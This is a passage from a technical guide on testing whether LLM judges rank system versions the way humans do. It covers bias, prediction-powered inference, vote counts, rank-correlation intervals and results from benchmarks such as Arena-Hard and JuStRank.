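von Däniken and colleagues applied the score to metrics for translation, summaries and chatbots. Across pairs of systems, its size had almost no correlation with how often the metric matched human preferences on single outputs (−0.01). Most of these were older trained metrics, not language models prompted to judge. Still, it shows that one can't assume an accurate metric is also an even-handed one.

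In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of the error in practice comes from bias. Across 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a translation is to a human one, picked the wrong system in 10.2% of pairs. They attributed 8.6 percentage points of this to bias, which would remain with an unlimited test set. For the summarisation metric ROUGE, bias accounted for nearly all of a 29.6% error rate.

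But Wei and Jia also found that BERTScore was as accurate at choosing between systems as about 600 human judgements per system. They treated the average crowdworker score as the truth, so their figures don't reflect any bias the crowdworkers had. A small sample of human votes can pick the wrong system by chance, and a biased judge can do better if its bias is smaller than the real difference between the systems. If the one-sided errors in the example lowered A's win rate by only one point instead of five, 10,000 verdicts would put A first about 98% of the time, compared with 71% for 200 customer votes.

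### Telling bias from quality

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the team can't correct for bias using the judge's verdicts alone when each thing being ranked has a fixed style. For instance, the team can't in that case add a term for long, elaborate answers to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate how much the judge favors them, and subtract that.

Suppose the rewritten agent always writes elaborate answers, the current agent never does, and the judge's verdicts put the rewritten agent 0.32 ahead in strength. That lead could be entirely quality, or it could be 0.12 quality and 0.20 the judge's preference for elaboration. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, so no number of verdicts can favour one over the other. A program that fits the statistical model will still print an estimate, but the split comes from an assumption built into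 the method, usually that quality and style are unrelated.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts about answers and found that collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. When Llama 3.1 8B judged sets of 30 answers, simply counting its verdicts recovered only half of the five best, and more comparisons didn't help. The bias towards elaborate answers was strong in several cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones, so each judge has to be tested for it.

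The team can resolve this in two ways. It can collect some trusted human votes and see whether the correction brings the judge closer to them. Or it can show the judge the same content in both styles, so that the quality is the same by design and any difference in the win rate must come from the style.

### How many human votes a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues study how far human votes can correct a judge and how many votes are still needed. In their setup, a version has a true score of 1 or 0 on each item, for example 1 if people preferred its answer to a random opponent's, and the judge also gives it a 1 or 0. The judge's bias for a version is the difference between its average judge score and its average true score. This bias is like the lean described earlier, and it may differ between versions.

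A judge that agrees with the true scores on a share r of items can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction. The judge's scores for two versions can be off in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). That threshold is 10 points at 95% agreement and 30 points at the 85% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%. These are worst-case figures, and a real judge with 85% agreement will usually do much better.

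The worst case can still arise naturally. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes/no questions, gets 80% right, and uses its answers as the key. Model X is right wherever the judge is and on another 5% of questions, and model Y is right wherever the judge is and on another 10%. X matches the key on 95% of questions and Y on only 90%, because every question on which a model improves on the judge counts against it. Models that are all strictly better than the judge in this way are therefore ranked in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

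In a test with real models, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, to supply the answer key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. A judge that compares two answers doesn't have to rely on its own answer, so the example is more worrying for questions with a right answer than for matters of taste.

Evaluators can correct for the judge's bias by estimating it from human votes on a random sample of items. Suppose the 95% judge picks A on 47% of 10,000 requests. On another 200 requests, customers pick A five percentage points more often than the judge does. Adding the five points gives an estimate of 52% for customers. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average however biased the judge is. But the correction is estimated from only 200 votes, so any single estimate can be off.

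Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can make each human vote worth at most 1 / (1 − c²) votes, where c is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores on single items. They also prove that c² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, 200 human votes plus any number of verdicts are worth at most 400 human votes alone.

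High agreement is easy to get when a model is nearly always right. A judge that marks every answer correct will agree 90% of the time with the true scores of a model that is right 90% of the time, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The proof covers methods that are right on average, treat the judge as a black box and draw the human-labelled items at random. The condition on the judge's agreement is the most likely to fail. Dorner and colleagues consider a new model that is better than its judge, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. If judging is easier, or the judge is the better model, the limit rises. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each human vote worth up to four.

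The condition also fits exams better than pairwise comparisons. Two near-equal versions each win about half the time, so almost any useful judge has an agreement above the version's score. The factor of two then no longer follows, but the more general limit still applies. For an evenly split pair and errors that don't depend on the version, c is 2q − 1. The 66% judge then makes 200 votes worth about 223, and a judge needs to match more than 85% of votes to more than double their worth. The 95% judge whose errors all favour B would mislead the team on its own, but with votes to correct it, it could make 200 votes worth about 1,100, which makes it far more useful than the 66% judge.

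In tests, the factor-of-two limit mostly held even where the condition was not met. On MMLU, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far below two. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

A team might need fewer votes if it could reuse the bias estimate from one version for the next. The proofs rule this out because they allow the bias to be completely different for each model. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for three agents with the same underlying model and similar prompts. But reusing the estimate would be risky for an agent with a new writing style, since the judge's bias may depend on style.

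### Errors on close pairs

Real judges make most of their errors when two outputs are close in quality. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 pick which of two candidates had the higher value of a known property. The model was near chance on similar candidates and right about 65% of the time on the most different ones.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model they use, a text that is stronger by 0.1 should win about 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is almost as likely and barely affects the fit. If the difference is 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence against the true order. Errors on close pairs also tend to go both ways and cancel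 out, and if they change the ranking, they mostly swap neighbours.

In a simulation testing the idea, every judge matched the human vote on exactly 60% of comparisons, and the judges differed only in where their errors fell. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart. The effect shrank at higher agreement rates, because all the judges then ranked well.

They also ran six small language models as judges on 200 school reading texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text both times on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with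 Spearman's ρ of 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for nano.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking quality correlated strongly with consistency on the furthest pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25). With 12 data points, the weak correlation could easily be chance. This part of the study measured whether judges agreed with themselves, so the evidence that disagreement with humans affects rankings the same way comes from the simulation.

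Similar evidence comes from ranking whole systems. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) ranked 11 search systems on each of four datasets, using relevance labels from a language model. On the main measure, these labels put 27 of the 220 system pairs in the opposite order from human labels, and in 20 of those 27 the order from human labels was uncertain. A pair counted as uncertain if its order under human labels flipped in more than 5% of random resamples, which is a generous test.

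This offers the support team only limited reassurance. Brocai and Becker ranked texts of widely varying quality and compared each with 199 others, so there were plenty of easy pairs to keep the ranking accurate. A team with three similar agents may have none, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the versions are close.

Errors on close outputs can also favour one version. Suppose agent A is slightly better on 60 requests and agent B is much better on the other 40. Customers notice the small difference every time and prefer A by 60 to 40. A judge that guesses on the close requests and is always right on the clear ones gives A 30 wins and B 70. It picks the wrong agent even though it has no bias towards B's style and matches customers on 70% of requests. The team can detect this problem by calculating agreement separately for the requests where customers preferred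 A, on which the judge is right half the time, and those where they preferred B, on which it is always right.

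## How many versions and judgements a test needs

Suppose the support team tests its judge on two agents, the current one and the rewritten one. The judge and the customers can rank them in the same order or in opposite orders, so ρ and τ can only be 1 or −1. A judge that picked at random would score 1 half the time. Rank correlation is therefore nearly useless with only two agents, and the team has to compare win rates instead.

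### Testing two versions

A win rate from a sample of requests is uncertain. The usual way to show this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a win rate w on n items without ties, it is roughly

w ± 1.96 √(w(1 − w) / n)

The judge preferred the rewritten agent on 116 of 200 requests, or 58%, with an interval from 51% to 65%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the judge's preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The team calculates an interval for the customers' votes in the same way and compares the two. The table shows three possible results, each with 200 customer votes.

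| Judge's win rate for the rewritten agent | Customers' win rate for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (51% to 65%) | 60% (53% to 67%) | Agreement |
| 58% (51% to 65%) | 42% (35% to 49%) | Reversal |
| 58% (51% to 65%) | 52% (45% to 59%) | Undecided |

The result is agreement if both intervals lie on the same side of 50%, reversal if they lie on opposite sides, and undecided if either one includes 50%. In the last row ρ is 1, but the customers could easily prefer the other agent.

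*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applied a similar test to summarisation metrics. For every pair of systems, it checked whether human scores on 100 summaries differed significantly, then measured how well each metric's scores predicted the result. The best metric varied between datasets, which is a reason to test a judge on the team's own requests.

The number of votes a test needs depends on how far apart the versions are. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. This takes roughly 2 / (w − 0.5)² votes, where w is the true win rate.

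| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 70% | about 47 |

If one version's lead over another is half as large, a test needs four times as many votes to detect it. With 200 votes, the team can expect to detect a 60% preference but will usually miss a 55% one.

These numbers apply to the customers and the judge separately. If the true win rate is 55% for both and the team uses 780 items, each has an 80% chance of giving a clear result. The chance that both give one is only 64% if their results are independent, and somewhat higher if they tend to agree on the same items. Judge verdicts cost little, so the team can make up most of this shortfall by running the judge on several thousand more requests. The main remaining limit is the number of customer votes.

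An undecided result doesn't show that the agents are equal. To conclude that they are nearly equal, the team has to choose a range in advance, such as 47% to 53%, and get an interval that fits entirely inside it. Even if customers split evenly, that takes about 1,070 votes.

The team may also want to know whether the judge favours one agent more than customers do. When the judge and customers assess the same requests, only the requests on which they disagree help answer this. Suppose the agent wins 58% of 200 requests according to the judge and 52% according to customers, and the two disagree on 30% of them. The interval for the six-point gap is then about −1.5 to 13.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Detecting a true six-point gap with 80% power would take about 650 requests, or about 215 if they disagreed on only 10%.

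These calculations assume that the team fixes the number of votes beforehand. If it checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises well above 5%. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that allows stopping at any time. The test works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the rewritten agent before each vote. If the bettor stakes 20% of the money each time, it grows by 20% when a customer prefers that agent and shrinks by 20% when a customer prefers the other. If customers don't prefer the rewritten agent overall, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A second bettor backs the current agent in the same way. The team can check after every vote and stop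 as soon as either bettor reaches 20 units. If the true win rate is 60%, this takes around 150 votes on average.

Their method also saves votes by using a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear human preference. It picks those prompts more often and uses weights to correct for the uneven selection. People still cast every vote, so a bad prediction wastes votes but doesn't raise the error rate above its limit. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combined these tests with a sorting algorithm and ranked whole sets of models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

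### Testing a handful of versions

A rank correlation becomes somewhat informative with more versions. A permutation test measures how informative it is by listing every possible order of the versions and counting how many match the human ranking at least as well as the judge's order.

Four versions have 24 possible orders. One matches the human ranking and one reverses it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A judge that ranks four versions exactly as people do therefore still does not pass the usual 5% test. Five versions have 120 possible orders, and a perfect match has a p-value of 0.017. But swapping one pair of neighbours lowers Spearman's ρ to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 0.083. Five orders have a ρ of at least 0.9 (the perfect match and four with one swap) and another five are their reversals, which gives 10/120.

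| Versions | Possible orders | p-value of a perfect match | Lowest ρ with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | under 0.001 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | under 0.001 | 0.65 |

With three agents, the support team cannot get a statistically significant correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking. It should run the two-version test on each of the three pairs of agents.

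Passing a permutation test is also a low bar, since it shows only that the judge does better than a random order. A confidence interval for ρ is more useful. A standard approximation is

tanh(arctanh ρ ± 1.96 √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)))

where n is the number of versions. A ρ of 0.9 has an interval from 0.53 to 0.98 with 10 versions, from 0.72 to 0.97 with 20, and from 0.81 to 0.95 with 50. The two judges in Han and Kim's study that reached 0.97 on nine models have an interval that starts at about 0.81. A difference of a few hundredths between two judges on ten models means very little.

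### Resampling items and versions

The formula doesn't account for how many items are behind each ranking, and it assumes roughly bell-shaped data. Bootstrapping avoids that assumption. The team draws 200 requests at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and keeps the judge's verdicts and the customers' votes together for each request. It then recomputes both rankings and their correlation. It repeats the whole process, including the draw, a thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations.

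Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, distinguish three ways to do this, and each suits a different purpose:

- Resampling items shows how the correlation could change with other requests but the same versions.
- Resampling versions shows how it could change with other versions but the same requests.
- Resampling both shows how it could change with new versions on new requests.

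A team choosing only among its present agents needs the first, but a team that also wants to use the judge on future agents needs the third.

One study tested three resampling methods on three summarisation datasets with 16 to 58 systems. It split the systems and documents in half at random, calculated a 95% interval for the correlation between metric and human scores from one half, and checked whether the correlation in the other half fell inside it. The interval contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time when only documents were resampled, 76% to 81% when only systems were, and 82% to 98% when both were. Because the other half has sampling error of its own, even a well-made 95% interval would contain its result only about 83% of the time under textbook conditions. By that standard, resampling both gives slightly cautious intervals, while resampling documents alone gives intervals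 that are clearly too narrow for predicting how a metric will do on new systems.

The conservative intervals can be discouragingly wide. For one version of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, the interval for τ with human judgements on 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be ordering under a tenth of pairs wrongly, or over half. With 58 systems on another dataset, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

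No calculation can make up for having few versions. Resampling versions, for example, makes no sense with only three agents. Of the 27 ways to draw three agents with repeats allowed, 21 include the same agent at least twice, so most resampled rankings would compare only one or two distinct agents.

Having the judge score more items does help, even without new human judgements. In a 2022 follow-up, Deutsch and colleagues calculated a metric's ranking from the 100 documents that people had judged, and again from all 11,490 in the test set. Using all of them cut the variance of the metric's scores by about 99% and made the confidence intervals for the correlation 16% to 51% narrower on average. The support team can do the same by running its judge on thousands of old requests and asking customers about only some of them, provided it picks those at random.

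If the number of verdicts is also limited, it is better to spread them across more prompts than to collect more comparisons on each prompt. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of verdicts, using more prompts gave better agreement with Chatbot Arena.

A quick way to check whether a test has enough items is to rank the versions on a subset of the items and compare that ranking with the one from the full set. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging the Judges*, which tested 42 sets of relevance labels produced by language models. Before relying on 25 search queries, they compared the systems' ranking on those 25 with the ranking on all 82. This check somewhat overstates agreement because the subset is part of the full set, so comparing two subsets with no overlap is a stricter test.

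### Comparing two judges

A team may want to choose, from several judges, the one that agrees best with its customers. Pairwise ordering accuracy is too coarse for this when there are few versions. Three versions form three pairs, so a judge can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and several judges will probably tie.

Metrics can tie even when a test includes 14 systems. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 metrics on 14 English–German translation systems, and ordinary pairwise accuracy gave them only 11 distinct scores, including a five-way tie. Soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how clearly the human and automatic scores separate each pair of systems, gave 21 distinct scores. Across six such datasets, using it revealed 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than ordinary pairwise accuracy did, and its results changed less when the researchers removed some of the translation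 systems. In 2024 the WMT conference made it the official measure for evaluating metrics on whole systems.

Soft accuracy depends on the number of votes, which is a drawback for product teams. Suppose the judge prefers the rewritten agent 58% of the time and customers prefer it 52% of the time. With 200 items each, the judge's p-value is about 0.01 and the customers' is about 0.31, so the credit for the pair is 0.70. With 2,000 items each and the same win rates, the customers' p-value falls to about 0.04 and the credit rises to 0.96, even though the judge hasn't improved. Soft accuracies are therefore comparable only when they come from the same votes.

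Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test to check whether one judge's correlation is higher than another's by more than chance. The test puts the two judges' scores on the same scale, randomly swaps them output by output, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In their simulation, the test could often distinguish ROUGE from a deliberately damaged copy that used only part of each summary. A bootstrap test and Williams' test, a common alternative in translation research, almost never could when they compared rankings of systems.

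### The limit set by human disagreement

Customers don't always agree with each other, and the team has only a sample of their votes, so even a judge that always ranked versions by true customer preference would not always match the observed human ranking. Suppose 52% of customers prefer the rewritten agent. A sample of 200 votes would put it first about 71% of the time, so even this judge would match the sample's ranking only that often. Two separate samples of 200 would give the same order only about 59% of the time.

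The team can estimate the limit by dividing its customers at random into two halves, ranking the versions separately from each half's votes, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. It then averages the correlation over many random splits. It should split by customer, not by vote, because one person's votes tend to be alike. If both halves vote on the same requests, the result reflects only disagreement between people. If they vote on different requests, it also reflects chance differences between the requests each half received.

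This average isn't yet the limit, for two reasons. Each half has only half the votes, so it is noisier than the full ranking. The comparison also involves two noisy rankings, whereas an ideal judge would have no noise of its own. If r is the correlation between the two halves' win rates, two standard formulas correct for this:

reliability of the full set of votes = 2r / (1 + r)

highest expected correlation for an ideal judge = √reliability

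With r = 0.80, the reliability is 0.89 and the limit is 0.94, so a judge with a correlation of 0.90 is much closer to the best possible result than it seems. The formulas apply to Pearson's r on win rates or strengths and are only approximate for ρ. For τ, simulation is easier. The team treats its fitted Bradley–Terry strengths as the truth, generates the same number of artificial votes from them many times, and averages the τ between the true ranking and each simulated one. The resulting limit is a little too high, because strengths fitted to noisy votes are usually more spread out than the real ones.

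The limit can be low even with careful raters. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two random sets of judged documents and ranked the systems from each, the τ between the two human rankings was at most 0.80 to 0.85. These figures come from resampling documents, so they don't separate disagreement between raters from differences between documents. Agreement was levelling off as the number of documents grew, and Deutsch and colleagues concluded that training raters better would probably help more than collecting more ratings.

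Human disagreement can set a low limit on how often a judge agrees with people, but it can't explain clear ranking mistakes. If customers prefer one agent to another by 70% to 30% on 500 votes, a judge that ranks the preferred agent second has made such a mistake.

### How the choice of versions changes the correlation

A team can raise a judge's correlation with human rankings by adding much weaker agents to the test, without changing the judge. Suppose customers rank four similar agents A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, D, A, C. The judge orders three of the six pairs correctly, as many as guessing would get on average, and both ρ and τ are 0. If the team adds a much weaker agent, such as one built on a very old model, and the judge correctly puts it last, ρ rises to 0.5. The table extends the example with more weak agents, all of which the judge ranks correctly.

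| Weak agents added | ρ | τ | Pairs in the right order among A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3 of 6 |

In the last row, the judge can't help the team choose among the four agents it might ship, even though the correlation would look respectable in a published paper.

The same effect appears in real data. For BERTScore, a summarisation metric, Deutsch and colleagues found a τ of 0.77 over all pairs of 16 systems, but only 0.42 over the 20% of pairs that BERTScore itself scored closest. A team that also groups pairs by its judge's scores can check how reliable the judge has been on pairs with a similar gap in win rate before collecting any human votes on a new pair. Gao and colleagues selected pairs by human ratings instead and found a similarly sharp fall for chat models.

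Adding versions can also lower the correlation if the judge misjudges a whole group of them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) showed this for search engines in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* by comparing 14 rankers, programs that order passages by how well they answer a query. Seven used language models, one was a traditional keyword search, and six were "oracles", which sort passages by the human relevance labels. One oracle followed the labels perfectly, and the other five had deliberate errors, made by swapping a few of the best passages with the worst. According to the human labels, the difference between every pair of oracles was statistically significant.

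Language models from Google's Gemini family then labelled the same passages, and the researchers ranked the 14 programs from those labels for the 2019 and 2020 editions of a standard search test, which had 43 and 54 queries. With the best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, τ with the human ranking on the six oracles alone was 0.60 for the 2019 edition and 0.87 for the 2020 edition. On all 14 programs, it was only 0.08 and 0.14.

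The cause was that Gemini 1.5 Pro placed all seven language-model rankers above every oracle, including the perfect one, while the four best oracles ranked higher than all seven with human labels in both years. On the 2019 queries, the perfect oracle scored 0.89 and the best language-model ranker 0.75 with human labels, on a scale where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.86 and 0.95 with Gemini's labels.

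Balog and colleagues read this as a strong bias towards rankers that use language models. They are probably right, but the design exaggerates the bias. The oracles sort by one set of human labels, mistakes included, so they are bound to score well against those same labels. Any judge that disagrees with some of the labels, even correctly, will give the oracles lower scores. The experiment shows that the judge and the language-model rankers assess relevance similarly to each other and differently from the human assessors, but it can't show how much of the difference is error by the judge.

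Significance tests on the judge's labels also erred in both directions. On the 2019 queries, they showed no significant difference between two rankers, although the human labels showed a clear one (p < 0.001). For another pair, they showed a significant difference in both years, while the human labels showed none in either year.

A team that tests agents of different kinds, such as some built on the judge's own model family and some not, should calculate agreement within each kind and between kinds, because one overall correlation can hide most of the differences. This choice matters just as much in studies of agents that act over many steps, which often include only a few versions.

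### Combining a few votes with many verdicts

A team can still use a judge that turns out to be biased. Prediction-powered inference, described in the previous section, estimates the judge's error from a small set of human votes and subtracts it from the judge's win rate. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends this method from one win rate to a whole ranking.

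Their method corrects the win rate of every version in this way. A weight between 0 and 1 controls how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate, and at 0 the estimate uses only human votes.

The method then estimates the joint uncertainty of the corrected win rates and checks whether one version in each pair is clearly ahead. This gives each version a range of possible ranks, called a rank-set. The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of versions that are clearly better, and the worst is the total number of versions minus the number that are clearly worse. Suppose the newer-model agent clearly beats the current one, but the rewritten agent is not clearly better or worse than either. The newer-model agent's rank is then 1 or 2, the current agent's is 2 or 3, and the rewritten agent's is anywhere from 1 to 3. These ranges are more useful to the team than a single list because they show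 that the current agent isn't the best and that the other two need more votes.

Chatzi and colleagues tested a method that combines a judge's verdicts with a smaller number of human votes, using Chatbot Arena data on 12 chat models. In each test, a judge decided 6,336 comparisons, and the method also received human votes on 990 of them. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank than they did with all 6,336 human votes. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 models. The rank-sets (the ranks each model could plausibly hold) were also too narrow with verdicts alone, which made the ranking look more certain than it was.

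Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 human votes gave better results than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not. All three models are long out of date. Still, the possibility that a weak judge adds nothing fits the previous section's theory that a judge's value depends on how strongly its scores correlate with human scores on single items.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

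- The human-judged comparisons and the rest come from the same fixed distribution. If the team collects votes only on easy requests, or customers' requests change after a product launch, the correction can be wrong.
- The votes are honest. Someone who votes strategically for one model will distort the result.
- The samples are large. The stated coverage holds in the limit, and the method gives no exact guarantee for, say, 60 votes.
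- Every pair of versions has comparisons, which becomes expensive for long lists.

Because the method allows the judge's bias to differ from version to version, each new version needs human votes of its own.

Teams often want to collect more votes on the comparisons that matter most, such as the one between the two leading agents, which breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by recording each pair's probability of selection and giving more weight to votes on pairs the team was unlikely to pick. It also weights the judge's predictions separately for each pair of versions, so they can have little influence where they don't help. Besides ranges of ranks, the method can certify that one version beats another or that a version is among the top few.

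### A test plan

The following steps apply all this to a team like the one in the example.

1. Write down the decision the judge will inform, the rule for ties, and the difference that is too small to matter, such as three points. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Choose versions that are about as close together as the ones the team will really have to choose between. With fewer than six, plan to rely on win rates. With more, leave out obviously weak versions or report results without them.
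3. Draw requests at random from real use. Set the number of votes per pair from the smallest preference worth detecting: about 780 for 55% and about 195 for 60%. Three agents at 55% need about 2,340 votes, and ten would need about 35,000.
4. Collect votes from customers who don't know which agent is which, with the answers in random order. Have at least two people vote on some of the requests, so that the team can see how often customers disagree.
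5. Run the judge on the same requests in both orders, then on as many other randomly chosen requests as the budget allows.
6. For each pair, calculate both win rates with their intervals and record agreement, reversal or undecided. With many pairs, use stricter intervals, since one in twenty comparisons of equal versions will look significant by chance.
7. Calculate each version's lean, and check whether it is larger for versions with a particular style or underlying model.
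8. With six or more versions, add ρ and τ with bootstrap intervals, for all pairs and for close pairs separately. Split the votes to estimate the highest correlation an ideal judge could reach.
9. Use the judge alone only for the kinds of comparison on which it agreed with customers. Where it reversed their order or the result was undecided, collect more votes and use them to correct its win rates.
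10. Repeat the test after any change to the judge's model or prompt, and when a new agent differs in kind from those already tested.

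## Judge rankings compared with separate human leaderboards

Most research has compared a judge's ranking of models with an existing human leaderboard, nearly always Chatbot Arena's, which is cheaper than having people vote on the same answers as the judge. Researchers give many models a fixed set of prompts and have the judge score the answers. The leaderboard's voters saw different prompts and answers. Because this design requires no new votes, one study can cover dozens of models and dozens of judges.

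The support team would use the same design if it ran its judge on 200 old requests and compared the result with past A/B tests, in which customers sent their own requests.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval, one of two benchmarks that made judge leaderboards popular, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the ranking by win rate with Chatbot Arena's ranking on the 38 models that appeared in both. Spearman's ρ was 0.94, and rose to 0.98 after a correction for answer length.

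Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for problem-solving. They kept prompts with at least six of these qualities, dropped topics with a low average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. A judge compares each answer from the model being tested with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Testing a model takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20.

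Across 20 models, Arena-Hard's ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's English ranking at ρ = 0.93 and τ = 0.80. The 98.6% correlation in Li and colleagues' abstract comes from comparing the rankings after adjusting both for length and formatting. Gao and colleagues put the correlations of the two benchmarks at around 0.95 and say this is why researchers have used the benchmarks so widely to develop models.

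These correlations depend heavily on which models a study includes. Length-corrected AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 across the 38 models its developers used and 0.92 across the 20 that Li and colleagues used. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, reported only 0.82 for AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard on a set of nine models. (Without ties, ρ can equal 0.82 or 0.86 with seven models but not with nine, so two models were probably missing.) Correlations from so few models are very imprecise. By the formula in the previous section, the interval for 0.86 on seven models runs from about 0.14 to 0.98, and even Arena-Hard's 0.93 on 20 models has an interval from 0.80 to 0.98.

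A benchmark can also have a high ρ even if it can't reliably tell models apart. MT-Bench had a ρ of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena on the same 20 models, not far below Arena-Hard. But Li and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for the models' scores were clearly separate for only 23% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87% on Arena-Hard. Because ρ depends only on rank order, MT-Bench still gets full credit for pairs it happened to order correctly, even when the difference in scores was well within the noise.

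### Different prompts and different voters

The choice of prompts alone can make a judge's ranking differ greatly from the leaderboard, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong. Li and colleagues drew two sets of 250 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, one using the Arena-Hard procedure and the other at random. With the same judge, the Arena-Hard set gave a ρ of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena, and the random set gave 0.46. Many real prompts are trivial (one of their examples is "hi"), and nearly any model can answer those well, so the random set gave the judge little basis for ranking the models.

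Agreement also depends on which human ranking is used. Arena-Hard's ρ rose from 0.93 to 0.97 when Li and colleagues replaced the human ranking from all English prompts with one from hard English prompts only. The judge's verdicts did not change, so some of the original disagreement came from comparing its verdicts on hard questions with human votes that included easier ones.

Comparing a judge's ranking with a separate human leaderboard measures only whether they agree on the order of versions, and usually can't show which of the judge's verdicts people would have disputed. The Arena data that Gera and colleagues used for JuStRank recorded which models were compared and which won, but not the users' prompts or the models' answers. The judges therefore couldn't evaluate the same conversations. JuStRank instead ran them on Arena-Hard's prompts, compared the result with Arena's ranking for hard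 English prompts, and assumed that the two sets of prompts were similar enough.

The support team's equivalent risk is that its 200 old requests differ from those in its A/B tests. If the old requests are mostly complaints that staff escalated, and the A/B tests covered all customers, even an accurate judge could give the top rank to a different agent from the one that won the A/B tests.

### JuStRank

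Gera and colleagues tested far more judges than the benchmark developers had. They used 48 judges to score 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which produced about 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 combined ten language models with four ways of prompting for a judgement. Chatbot Arena had human ratings for 59 of the 63 models, based on about 300,000 votes.

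The best judge was Qwen2.5-72B when asked for a verbal rating from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". Its τ with the human ranking was 0.83, so it put about 91% of the 1,711 model pairs in the same order as people and reversed about 150. Gera and colleagues tried more than 150 combinations of judge and method for turning scores into a ranking, and 20 of them had a τ between 0.80 and 0.83. With so many combinations tested, the best one's lead is probably partly due to luck.

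Size mattered less than one might expect. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, came second with 0.82, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B.

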